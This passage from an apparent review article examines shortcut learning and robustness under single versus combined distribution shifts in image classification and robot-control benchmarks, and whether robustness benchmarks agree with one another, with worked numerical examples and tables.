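All of this assumes that we know which feature is the core and which are shortcuts. Input–label pairs alone are not enough to tell. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this and illustrates it with two binary clues, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The data come from two equally large sources. The table shows how often each clue matches the label under two different causal models.

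| Causal model | Shape, source 1 | Shape, source 2 | Colour, source 1 | Colour, source 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

When the two sources are pooled, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time under both models. Each combination of matches and mismatches is also equally common under both models, with shape and colour both matching the label in 63.75% of cases. No method that uses only the pooled data can tell the two models apart, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such pooled dataset there is another causal model that fits it equally well but has different stable features.

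Alavi adds a consequence for the case of two clues. When the clues disagree, as in a picture of a waterbird on land, the right answer is "waterbird" if the bird determines the label and "landbird" if the background does. Any classifier's accuracies on such pictures under the two causal models must therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or lower.

Methods that seem to escape the result rely on a further assumption, and fail when it is false. EIIL, one of the methods Lin and colleagues tested, tries to infer the sources from the errors of an ordinary model. When the shortcut was right in only 10% of test cases, EIIL's accuracy was 67.2% with shape as the stable feature but 17.8% with colour. A method that was told the true sources, and looked for a feature with the same relation to the label in both sources, scored 66.4% with shape and 84.7% with colour.

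Knowing the sources helps only if they differ in ways that expose the shortcuts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that stable features are impossible to recover if the sources are too alike, and gives a sufficient condition under which every shortcut shows up in some difference between them. Data from two hospitals that stain tissue differently but use the same scanner can reveal that the stain is a shortcut, but not whether the scanner is one.

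A researcher who swaps an image's background and keeps its label specifies that the background should not matter. Passively collected data lacks this information, so synthetic tests have a real advantage, but only for the factors that somebody thought to edit.

### If the clues depend on each other or interact

Alavi's results assume a linear classifier, clues that are independent once the label is known, and edits that leave the core intact. They therefore apply better to shortcut tests such as Waterbirds than to ImageNet-C, where noise and blur damage the image of the object.

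Removing a shortcut can have a different effect when features aren't independent. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) describes a linear model that predicts a number from three true features and two shortcuts. In the only training example, the first true feature and both shortcuts equal 1, the other two true features equal 0, and the correct answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, which gives each of the three features that equal 1 a weight of 2/3. If the developer removes one shortcut, the remaining two each get a weight of 1.

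Reliance on the remaining shortcut has thus actually increased, which cannot happen relative to the core in Alavi's model. The worst-case guarantee fails too. Because the shortcuts are calculated from the true features, removing one raises the error for a one-unit change in the second feature from 4 to 5 and lowers it for the third from 4 to 2, so the larger error goes up. Khani and Liang saw a modest effect of this kind in a small network that detected lipstick in celebrity photographs, with earrings and hair colour as shortcuts. After they removed hair colour, accuracy on people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

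Interaction between factors would undermine the rule for partial coverage. With a core of 4 and two shortcuts of 1.5 each, the margin should be 1 when both shortcuts are reversed. If reversing them together lowers the margin by a further 2, it falls to −1, and the classifier fails even though the core outweighs the two shortcuts combined. Single tests would not reveal this, even if the researcher recorded margins. Interaction can also make the combined effect smaller. Two kinds of blur remove much of the same detail, so adding the second may do little extra damage.

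A sudden collapse in accuracy is weak evidence of interaction, though. In the first example, accuracy falls from 100% on each single test to 0% on the joint test, even though the effects add exactly. Independent failures can also cause a smaller drop. If two shifts each independently cause failure in a random 20% of tasks, 64% of tasks are unaffected by either. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, cautions that a joint score below the weakest single score does not by itself establish an interaction.

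## One shift against several, in image recognition and robot control

Mathematically, shifts can do more or less harm together than separately, so only experiments can show what happens in trained networks. Jeon and colleagues ran the largest experiment on images, testing 26 methods on eight datasets and training more than 100,000 models. In robotics, three teams have tested policies, the programs that turn camera images into a robot's movements, under one change and then under several. Two report that the changes compound, and one reports that they mostly do not.

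### How attribute labels make combined shifts

Jeon and colleagues use the same three kinds of shift as Wiles and colleagues: spurious correlations, scarce values (for example, very few red objects in training) and unseen values (no blue objects at all). In Jeon and colleagues' version of dSprites, the task is to identify which of three shapes an image shows. Each image also has one of three object colours, one of three background colours and one of three sizes. A spurious correlation holds in 99% of the training images, while the test set contains all 81 combinations equally often.

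Because every image has a label for every attribute, the researchers can combine shifts by choosing which images to train on. For example, they can tie object colour to shape and also leave out every purple background. Each dataset yields 33 training sets, 9 with one shift and 24 with two or three, so the five datasets give 165 pairs of training and test data. The controlled tests do not all use synthetic images, since CelebA and DeepFashion contain ordinary photographs of people.

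Three more collections bring the total to 168: iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW, which contains satellite pictures from different years and regions. The shifts in these occur naturally. In iWildCam, for example, the test cameras are new and some species are much rarer than others, so at least two shifts occur together.

### Spurious correlations outweigh the other shifts

Most methods did worse under combined shifts than under single ones, and average accuracy fell as the number of shifts rose. But a spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than scarce and unseen values did together, and adding either of them to a spurious correlation lowered it almost no further.

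A floor may explain part of this. A classifier that looks only at object colour is right on a third of the dSprites test images, which is no better than guessing. On CelebA, where the task is to tell men from women, the same kind of classifier would be right half the time. The closer a spurious correlation pushes a model to that level, the less accuracy a second shift can take away. (The comparison rests mainly on dSprites and CelebA, because the other datasets had too few images to keep the training sets equal in size.)

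The result doesn't contradict Alavi's examples either. Jeon and colleagues always combine different kinds of shift, so none of their training sets contains two spurious correlations. Alavi's classifier passes both single tests and fails the joint one when the training set does contain two.

Another of their findings lends some support to one-factor tests. A method that helped under one kind of shift tended to help under the others, even those it was not designed for. If this holds widely, one-factor tests are a reasonable guide to which method will do best when shifts combine.

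However, the evidence for this is raw accuracy, and all four augmentation methods also raised accuracy when there was no shift. The training sets were tiny, with 1,091 images for dSprites, 227 for CelebA and as few as 49 for Shapes3D. A method that makes better use of a few images would score well under every shift. Accuracy without shift is therefore a confounder here too, and the experiment does not correct for it.

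The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for networks trained from scratch and for networks that started from ImageNet training.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Augmentation (4 methods) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Shortcut removal (3 methods) | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
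| Worst-group training (2 methods) | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |

Jeon and colleagues say that the controlled results agree with the real ones, and that augmentation and pretraining help on both. This is clearly true for pretraining, but for augmentation it depends on whether the network was pretrained. With pretrained networks, augmentation added about 2 points on the controlled datasets and nearly 7 on the real ones. With networks trained from scratch, it added 7 points on the controlled datasets but lost almost 3 on the real ones. Most of that loss came from Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, where accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.2%. Wiles and colleagues had also found that random colour changes hurt accuracy on those slides.

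### General-purpose models: 82% on controlled data, 32% on real data

The experiment also included seven general-purpose models, among them two versions of CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. They received no training on any of the datasets and had to match each image to one of the possible answers. Their average accuracy was 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the real datasets. GPT-4o did best on the real ones, at 45.2%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

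This 50-point gap can't be attributed to natural or combined shifts, because the tasks are so different. The controlled datasets have two to five possible answers, such as skirt or no skirt. The answers are animal species in iWildCam and types of building or land use in fMoW, so both have many more possible answers. The models averaged 19.9% and 18.2% on them, respectively. Camelyon17 has only two answers, tumour or no tumour, but recognizing a tumour takes specialist knowledge. The models averaged 58.4% on it, when guessing would give about 50%.

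Further training closed most of the gap for some models. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam, from 51.1% to 95.3% on Camelyon17 and from 16.3% to 72.7% on fMoW. New cameras and new hospitals cannot have been the main obstacle if a model copes with them once it has learned the task. (InstructBLIP was an exception on iWildCam, where it reached only 12.1%.)

LLaVA-1.5's score on dSprites also depended on how the researchers worded the question, ranging from 49.0% to 86.4%. The averages use the best wording for each dataset.

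### Fourteen changes at once

Robot control is a harder test of whether shifts compound, since a policy makes many decisions in a row and one bad grasp can ruin the attempt. Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, built a benchmark of 20 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing a wine bottle in a rack. It has fourteen factors:

- the colour, texture and size of the object that the robot handles
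- the colour, texture and size of the object that receives it, such as the rack
- the colour and texture of the table, and the texture of the walls
- lighting, distracting objects and camera position
- friction and mass

Four policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task, none of which included the changes used in testing. Changing a single factor typically cut success rates by 30% to 50%, and changing all factors together cut them by at least 75%. The success rate of PerAct, a policy that works from a three-dimensional grid of the scene, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%.

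Those percentages are weaker evidence of compounding than they look, because two of the four policies could hardly do the tasks even under normal conditions. R3M and MVP, which use image networks pretrained on other data, succeeded in about 3% of unchanged trials and in under 1% with everything changed. Even PerAct never succeeded at six of the twenty tasks in their normal state. The results are also noisy, because each comes from 25 attempts by a policy that the team trained once. For example, RVT, the remaining policy, put meat on a grill in 12% of normal attempts and in 40% of attempts with everything changed.

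PerAct's success rate fell about as much in the joint test as it would if the factors acted independently. Seven of the factors apply to every task. When only one of these was changed, PerAct's success rate ranged from 67% of its baseline (new table textures) to slightly above the baseline (new camera positions). Multiplying the seven ratios gives 28% of the baseline, or a success rate of about 10%. The joint test also changes up to seven other factors, so a success rate of 6.4% is unsurprising even if the factors do not interact.

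The joint test also makes the tasks themselves harder. When the team trained PerAct on demonstrations that included all the changes, its success rate on the joint test rose to 27.5%, still below the 34.5% that the original version reached in normal scenes. Added difficulty therefore accounts for about a quarter of the fall in success rate.

A fifth policy, VoxPoser, plans with a large language model and was not trained on the tasks. It failed completely at 18 of the 20 tasks. At the other two, it did slightly better with everything changed than in normal scenes, scoring 80% against 76% at sliding a block and 40% against 32% at putting a ball through a hoop. The researchers had labelled the objects for it by name, which may have protected it from changes in appearance.

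### Checking the simulation with a real arm

Pumacay and colleagues also trained PerAct on four of the tasks with a real robot arm, using 3D-printed copies of the simulated objects. When one factor changed at a time, its success rates agreed fairly well with those of a version trained in simulation. The average R² was 0.614, so one set of success rates accounted for about 61% of the variation in the other. R² was about 0.5 for object colour, table texture and camera position, and as high as 0.94 for table colour. Each value pools four tasks, so part of the agreement may only reflect that some tasks are easier than others in both settings.

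The evidence on combined changes is much weaker than it appears. The team compared three deliberately arranged combinations with three everyday scenes (a workbench, a dining table and a study table) that contained the same kinds of change. They reported correlations of 0.75, 0.01 and 0.83, but the published trial results give those numbers only when the correlations are squared. The correlations themselves are −0.87, −0.10 and −0.91. They mean little in any case, because they pair trials by order, and nothing connects the first trial in one setting with the first trial in the other.

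The averages are more useful. Success rates were 24%, 64% and 36% in the arranged combinations, and 12%, 46% and 20% in the matching everyday scenes. The three combinations ranked in the same order in both settings, but the arranged versions overstated success by 12 to 18 percentage points. Each average covers only 50 attempts at a single task, so this is weak evidence at best.

### A study in which most pairs did not compound

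A year earlier, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) had reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. Their real robot picked up objects such as cans and crisp packets from a cabinet top. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in familiar conditions, compared with 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distracting objects, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles.

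The robot succeeded 55.6% of the time with a new table texture and a new background, and 50.0% of the time with a new table texture and new distracting objects. Both figures are close to the 52.8% for the new table texture alone, so the second change did not seem to lower the success rate.

They then tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation, on three tasks. For factors *A* and *B*, they compared the success rate under both changes with the rate under the harder one:

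$$\frac{P_{AB}-\min(P_A,P_B)}{\min(P_A,P_B)}$$

For 16 of the 21 pairs, the result was between −6% and 6%. Some of the other pairs were even easier than the harder of their two factors alone, including new lighting combined with new distracting objects. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers can study such factors one at a time, and that progress on one may carry over to scenes where several change. Their study is the clearest support for one-factor testing in the robotics literature.

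Their measure has a weakness, though. Suppose the two factors act independently, so that each removes its usual share of successes. With $P_0$ for the success rate in familiar conditions, the joint rate is then $P_A P_B/P_0$. If *A* is the harder factor, the measure becomes

$$\frac{P_B}{P_0}-1$$

which is just the share of successes that the easier factor removes on its own, with a minus sign. If new backgrounds alone cost 3% of successes, a pair that includes them will score −3% and count as not compounding, even though the background has done all its usual damage. Small joint effects are therefore what one would expect whenever one member of the pair is nearly harmless.

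The real-robot results are also inconclusive. The percentages are consistent with 36 attempts per condition. If so, the three success rates near 50% represent 19, 20 and 18 successes, and each has a margin of error of about 16 points.

### Fifteen pairs with 2,000 trials each

Sample size is much less of a problem in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which several of the models succeed more than 95% of the time.

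Changing just one factor sharply lowered the scores of many of the models. π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a new camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a new starting pose for the robot arm. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 97.1% in normal scenes, 59.7% with new viewpoints and 37.2% with new starting poses.

Fei and colleagues then ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six factors and each of their 15 pairs. They measured compounding with a covariance among successful trials, which is negative exactly when the joint success rate is lower than $P_A P_B/P_0$, the rate for independent factors. The covariance was negative for all 15 pairs and statistically significant for 12.

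The next table compares some of these pairs with those from the real robot. "Added" subtracts both drops from the normal success rate, and "multiplied" assumes the factors are independent. All figures are percentages.

| Study | Changes | Harder one alone | Added | Multiplied | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | Table texture, background | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 55.6 |
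| Xie and colleagues | Table texture, distracting objects | 52.8 | 41.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Fei and colleagues | Object layout, lighting | 71.8 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 |
| Fei and colleagues | Camera, background | 57.3 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Fei and colleagues | Camera, starting pose | 39.1 | −0.7 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

(The normal success rate of 97.1% comes from a separate experiment with the same model. Even with a normal rate of 100%, all 15 pairs would fall below the multiplied prediction.)

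The camera and background pair shows the clearest interaction. OpenVLA-OFT kept 88% of its successes when only the background changed. When the camera had already moved, changing the background left it with only 66% of its remaining successes, perhaps because a moved camera shows more of the changed surfaces. The result for layout and lighting together was within four points of the prediction for independent factors, and the difference was not significant.

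Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable", which seems too strong. Multiplying the single-factor results predicted the joint results fairly well, though the prediction was too high for all 15 pairs, by 3 to 13 points and by about 7 on average.

### A low drop for the wrong reason

In the same experiments, one single-factor score made a model seem better at understanding language than it was. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 15.6 points. But when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks barely changed. Success fell almost to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene. Told to pick up the butter, the model would still pick up the alphabet soup, as in the original task.

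The model had learned which movements go with which scene and made little use of the words. A test that changes only the wording cannot detect this, because the correct action stays the same. The researchers therefore left language out of their pair experiment.

### What reconciles the results

Much of the disagreement about compounding comes from the choice of comparison. By Xie and colleagues' measure, every pair in the LIBERO-Plus experiment compounds, with joint success rates 18% to 51% below the rate for the harder factor alone. Compared with the multiplied prediction, all 15 pairs still compound, but modestly. If the two drops are added instead, 8 of the 15 pairs do better than expected. But adding is a poor standard for large drops. For camera and starting pose, it predicts a success rate below zero, so any result would count as better than expected.

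But the choice of comparison does not explain why one robot lost almost nothing from a second change while OpenVLA-OFT lost a great deal. The most likely reasons are the training data and the choice of factors. Xie and colleagues trained their real robot on more than 115,000 demonstrations from three locations, and for the joint tests they picked the factors that varied most in those data. Camera angle was the hardest factor and had never varied in training, and they did not pair it with any other. Their simulated policies had also trained in scenes that differed in every factor. By contrast, Pumacay and colleagues' policies were trained without any of the fourteen changes.

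Very low and very high scores also make it hard to see how factors combine. R3M and MVP had almost no successes to lose, so their results are weak evidence on this. Like Alavi's classifier, a policy can have enough margin to tolerate either of two changes but not both, and near-perfect scores on the single-factor tests would not reveal this.

A joint rate below the multiplied prediction can arise without any interaction. For example, one of two tasks might fail whenever the camera moves, and the other whenever the background changes. Each change alone then gives an average success rate of 50%, so multiplying predicts 25% for both together, but the true joint rate is 0%. If both changes made the same task fail, the joint rate would be 50%. Averages over many tasks cannot distinguish these cases from real interaction. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) addresses this by running the same starting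 configurations under each change alone and under all of them together, which shows whether the same configurations fail each time. It also fixes the strength of most changes on a common scale. At the highest level, for example, the robot's gripper starts 20.6 cm from its usual position.

Even for one policy, how a factor is defined can decide the outcome. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) found that policies that had seen some combinations of horizontal and vertical shadow direction coped with new combinations of the same values. They did not reliably cope with new combinations of a lamp's position and direction, probably because where the light falls depends on both, so turning the lamp has a different effect after it has been moved. The paper recommends checking by experiment that factors combine well before relying on them.

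### Results from 2026

Scores on tests that change one factor at a time have risen quickly. In October 2025, Fei and colleagues ran existing models on the full LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which changes one factor per task, and the best model succeeded 69.6% of the time. A version of OpenVLA-OFT that they trained further on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes reached 79.5%. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on the benchmark and 98.2% in normal scenes.

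Such gains spread unevenly. Fei and colleagues' extra demonstrations included new camera angles but not new starting poses. Success with new viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. As in image recognition, training on some factors helped a little with one that was missing, but it helped much more with the factors in the training data. The model in *ΔWAM* has since reached 96.2% with new starting poses, so that weakness has largely gone, but new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult for it.

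A total score of 87.8% still measures performance under one change at a time. If two independent changes each left a policy with 88% of its successes, it would keep about 77% under both. In the 2025 experiment, performance under every pair of changes was worse than this kind of calculation predicts. Newer models may handle combined changes better than OpenVLA-OFT did.

Some evidence suggests that training can help with combined changes. *RoboAug* (2026) tested robot policies with new backgrounds, new lighting and distracting objects together. Policies trained without augmentation succeeded in an average of 9% of attempts across five tasks. Three earlier augmentation methods raised this to between 18% and 31%, and RoboAug's method, which creates varied scenes from a single annotated example, raised it to 47%. The study also tested each factor alone, but with a different and wider range of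 changes, so its results cannot show how much of the remaining failure comes from the combination.

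## Do robustness benchmarks agree with one another?

A method that does best on one benchmark is a good general choice only if it also ranks highly on others. In an early large comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested ordinary training (ERM) and eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. No specialized method's average beat that of ordinary training by more than one point.

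Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, or pictures from camera traps at different locations. A method trains on all the domains except one, and its score is its accuracy on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network, the same data augmentation and 20 random choices of settings, then repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the best specialized method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. CORAL makes the statistics of a network's internal features match across domains. On four of the datasets, their ordinary training also beat the best published result of a specialized method by 0.8 to 2.0 points, partly because they used a larger network than most earlier work.

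The methods' relative performance varied considerably between datasets, which the averages don't show. DANN was the best of the nine methods on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and the worst on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles. Group DRO was within two points of ordinary training on six datasets but 7.5 points worse on DomainNet.

The most striking case is Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which colour usually matches the label in two domains and usually contradicts it in the third. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data from the training domains, all nine methods scored about 52%. When they used data from the test domain instead, ordinary training scored 58.5%, while invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain, scored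 70.2%. On the other six datasets IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ordinary training, so the two methods' averages over all seven were almost equal. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept choosing settings with test-domain data as a valid benchmark, since a real user has no labelled data from an unseen domain.

*Change Is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 22 methods and to shifts in the make-up of the data, such as rare or missing subgroups. It too found no method that consistently beat ordinary training. But Wiles and colleagues found large gains on their mostly synthetic datasets, so whether robustness methods seem to have made progress depends quite heavily on the benchmarks.

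### The best method on Waterbirds, second worst on NICO++

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues to calculate how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on which methods did better. Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, a form of last-layer retraining called DFR, was second worst on NICO++.

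The methods' scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++, so the result wasn't caused by scores too close together to rank meaningfully.

Bell and colleagues then ran the methods themselves on eleven benchmarks, and eight different methods came first on at least one. On Waterbirds, LISA now came first instead of DFR, even though they had followed Yang and colleagues' procedure. The ranking of methods may therefore be unstable even on a single benchmark.

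Averaging the benchmarks would be a poor remedy if some of them don't measure what they are supposed to. Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark of robustness to shortcuts:

- Ordinary training must fail on it. Its accuracy should differ between groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, because otherwise there is no problem to fix.
- The methods must get different worst-group accuracies, or the benchmark cannot show which is better.
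- It must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. This is convergent validity.

### Measuring how much of the difficulty comes from the shortcut

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues use a statistic, *K*, for how much harder the shortcut makes the task. They train the same network twice. One copy, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, gets ordinary training. For the other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, they weight each training example by the inverse of its group's size, so that the 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as any other group. Then they compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the test images $X$ in the worst group:

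$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Suppose that for a typical image of a waterbird on land, the reweighted copy gives the correct label a probability of 80% and the ordinary copy gives it 20%. The ratio is 4, so *K* is about 1.4, close to the published value of 1.32 for Waterbirds. This assumes *K* is an average per image, as the size of the published values suggests. A *K* near zero means reweighting makes almost no difference, so something other than the shortcut probably makes the group hard. A negative *K* means reweighting makes the model worse on that group.

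*K* reflects how often the shortcut and the label occur together, and also how easily the network learns the shortcut and the real task. Counting co-occurrences alone would miss that a network given only greyscale images cannot use colour as a shortcut, however well colour predicts the label. In Waterbirds, *K* fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds, because the backgrounds were less useful, and rose when they added noise to the birds.

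Bell and colleagues calculated each benchmark's convergent validity from how quickly its agreement with the others declined as the difference in *K* grew. In the table of results, "group spread" is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across groups under ordinary training. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants to check their approach.

| Benchmark | Task | *K* | Group spread | Requirements met |
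| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | 2.39 | 23.6 | All |
| CheXpert | Findings in chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.5 | All |
| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water | 1.32 | 12.7 | All |
| Citybirds | Birds in urban or rural scenes | 1.32 | 15.6 | All |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | 1.00 | 19.4 | All |
| Colored MNIST | Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | All |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | All |
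| NICO++ | Objects in varied surroundings | −0.47 | 11.1 | All |
| Animals vs. Plants | Pictures from Asia and Europe | 0.22 | 6.5 | First two |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | −0.15 | 10.8 | First two |
| ImageNetBG | Objects against backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | None |

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. ImageNetBG clearly fails, since ordinary training does about equally well on all its groups. But there is no fixed threshold for how much methods must differ on a benchmark. MetaShift passes with a spread of 2.95 points between methods, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. The verdict on MultiNLI is also weak, because its *K* comes from a language model, and Bell and colleagues say that such values aren't comparable with those from an image network. That leaves only CivilComments, the other text benchmark in the set, to compare it with, which is too little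 to establish a trend.

NICO++ passes all three requirements, even though its *K* suggests that shortcuts aren't the main reason it is hard. That would help explain why it disagrees with Waterbirds, since a method can be very good at preventing reliance on a background and still not help a model that struggles with NICO++ for other reasons. The Waterbirds ranking still holds, but for a narrower problem than robustness in general.

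### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset calculate its *K*, find the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and use the method that did best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with using group DRO, which had the best average on all benchmarks, and with using ReSample, which had the best average on valid benchmarks only. ReSample shows small groups to the network more often.

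The closest-benchmark rule gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets, but the wins were small and one of the losses was large. For MetaShift, the rule chose LISA, which scored 72.3%, while ReSample scored 80.0%. Matching benchmarks by *K* in this way averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, slightly worse than using ReSample everywhere (72.3%) and slightly better than using group DRO everywhere (71.5%).

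These results support dropping invalid benchmarks before averaging, but only modestly. ReSample beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, in two cases by less than 0.2 points. Group DRO, ReSample and two other simple methods, ReWeight and CRT, had high and fairly steady worst-group accuracy across all the benchmarks. So some methods are reasonable general choices even though their exact ranking changes from one benchmark to another. Unlike ordinary training, they require information on which group each example belongs to, or at least how common each class is.

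### When a shift exposes a shortcut

Both the disagreement between benchmarks and the good results of ordinary training may depend on whether a benchmark penalizes shortcuts. The evidence comes from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy under shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* and found it outside ImageNet, in variants of CIFAR-10, satellite pictures, camera-trap photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

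The finding was reassuring because it suggested that improving ordinary accuracy would also improve robustness. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a warning. If a model gains ordinary accuracy by using a shortcut, and the shift makes that shortcut fail, its accuracy under shift should fall. So when accuracy under shift rises instead, the shift may not have made the shortcut fail.

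A simplified example with coloured digits illustrates this. Suppose a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time, both in training and under shift, and its colour does so 90% of the time in training. One model uses only shape, another uses only colour, and a third uses shape on a random half of the pictures and colour on the other half. The table shows each model's accuracy for different levels of colour reliability under shift.

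| Test data | Shape only | Half and half | Colour only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (colour right 90%) | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Shifted, colour right 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Shifted, colour right 60% | 75% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Shifted, colour right 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

In the second row, the shortcut has become less reliable, and every model that uses it loses accuracy. But colour still predicts the label better than shape does, so the models keep their order. A researcher would see accuracy on the line and might conclude that shortcuts do no harm. The order reverses only when colour becomes less reliable than shape. This can happen while colour is still positively correlated with the label, but the effect is much stronger if the correlation turns negative.

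Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive general conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives one such condition, close to the example, which requires that the shortcut's correlation with the label reverse or that its signal become weak enough relative to the noise. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to shortcuts but doesn't meet the conditions. They audit the leading datasets in two collections, DomainBed (assembled by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) and WILDS, and find that most show accuracy on the line.

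If most DomainBed datasets do not penalize shortcuts, a method that removes them has little to gain there and may lose something useful. The specialized methods' failure to beat ordinary training in the 2020 comparison would then be partly due to the datasets. IRM had its large lead on Colored MNIST, where the designers reversed the shortcut on purpose, although only with settings chosen on test data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* similarly suggests that methods using group information are suited to simple, strongly shifting shortcuts, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, but may not be suited to the subtler and more complex shifts in DomainBed.

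Accuracy on the line is also the baseline for effective robustness, so a model can have high effective robustness on such a dataset without avoiding shortcuts.

The pattern can mislead as a diagnosis in two ways. First, a benchmark without accuracy on the line may still be a bad test of shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce a negative correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Second, the pattern depends on which models are compared. If they all rely on the shortcut to the same degree, they will differ only in general quality, and their accuracies may line up even under a shift that lowers all of them. Teney and colleagues (2023) found other patterns on some real datasets when they tested a more varied set of models.

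### Test sets that contain their own counterexamples

A natural test set can show accuracy on the line overall, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on it, even when those models do worse on most of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of seven test sets. They then searched for the images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

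The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth. The correlation between their accuracy on ordinary data and on shifted data was 0.86 across the whole test set, but −0.60 in a subset with 77% of the images. The positive trend must therefore have come from the remaining 23%. In other datasets, the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation (below −0.3) covered about half of CivilComments, a quarter to two fifths of the tissue slides in Camelyon17, a quarter of a camera-trap set and 6% of PACS, which shows objects in different artistic styles.

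The researchers searched for subsets with a negative correlation, but the small subset in PACS suggests that they could not have found one in just any dataset. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so mislabelled or very hard images don't explain the result. It is less clear what the subsets have in common. In the camera-trap set, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the others tended to be centred and in daylight. In the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions was only slightly more common in the subset (68%) than in the whole test set (61%).

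The reversal also hasn't appeared in general-purpose models. Vision-language models tested without further training had positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on all the selected subsets for which the study gives a figure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen the public datasets in training, or the ordinary and shifted images may have been equally unfamiliar to them.

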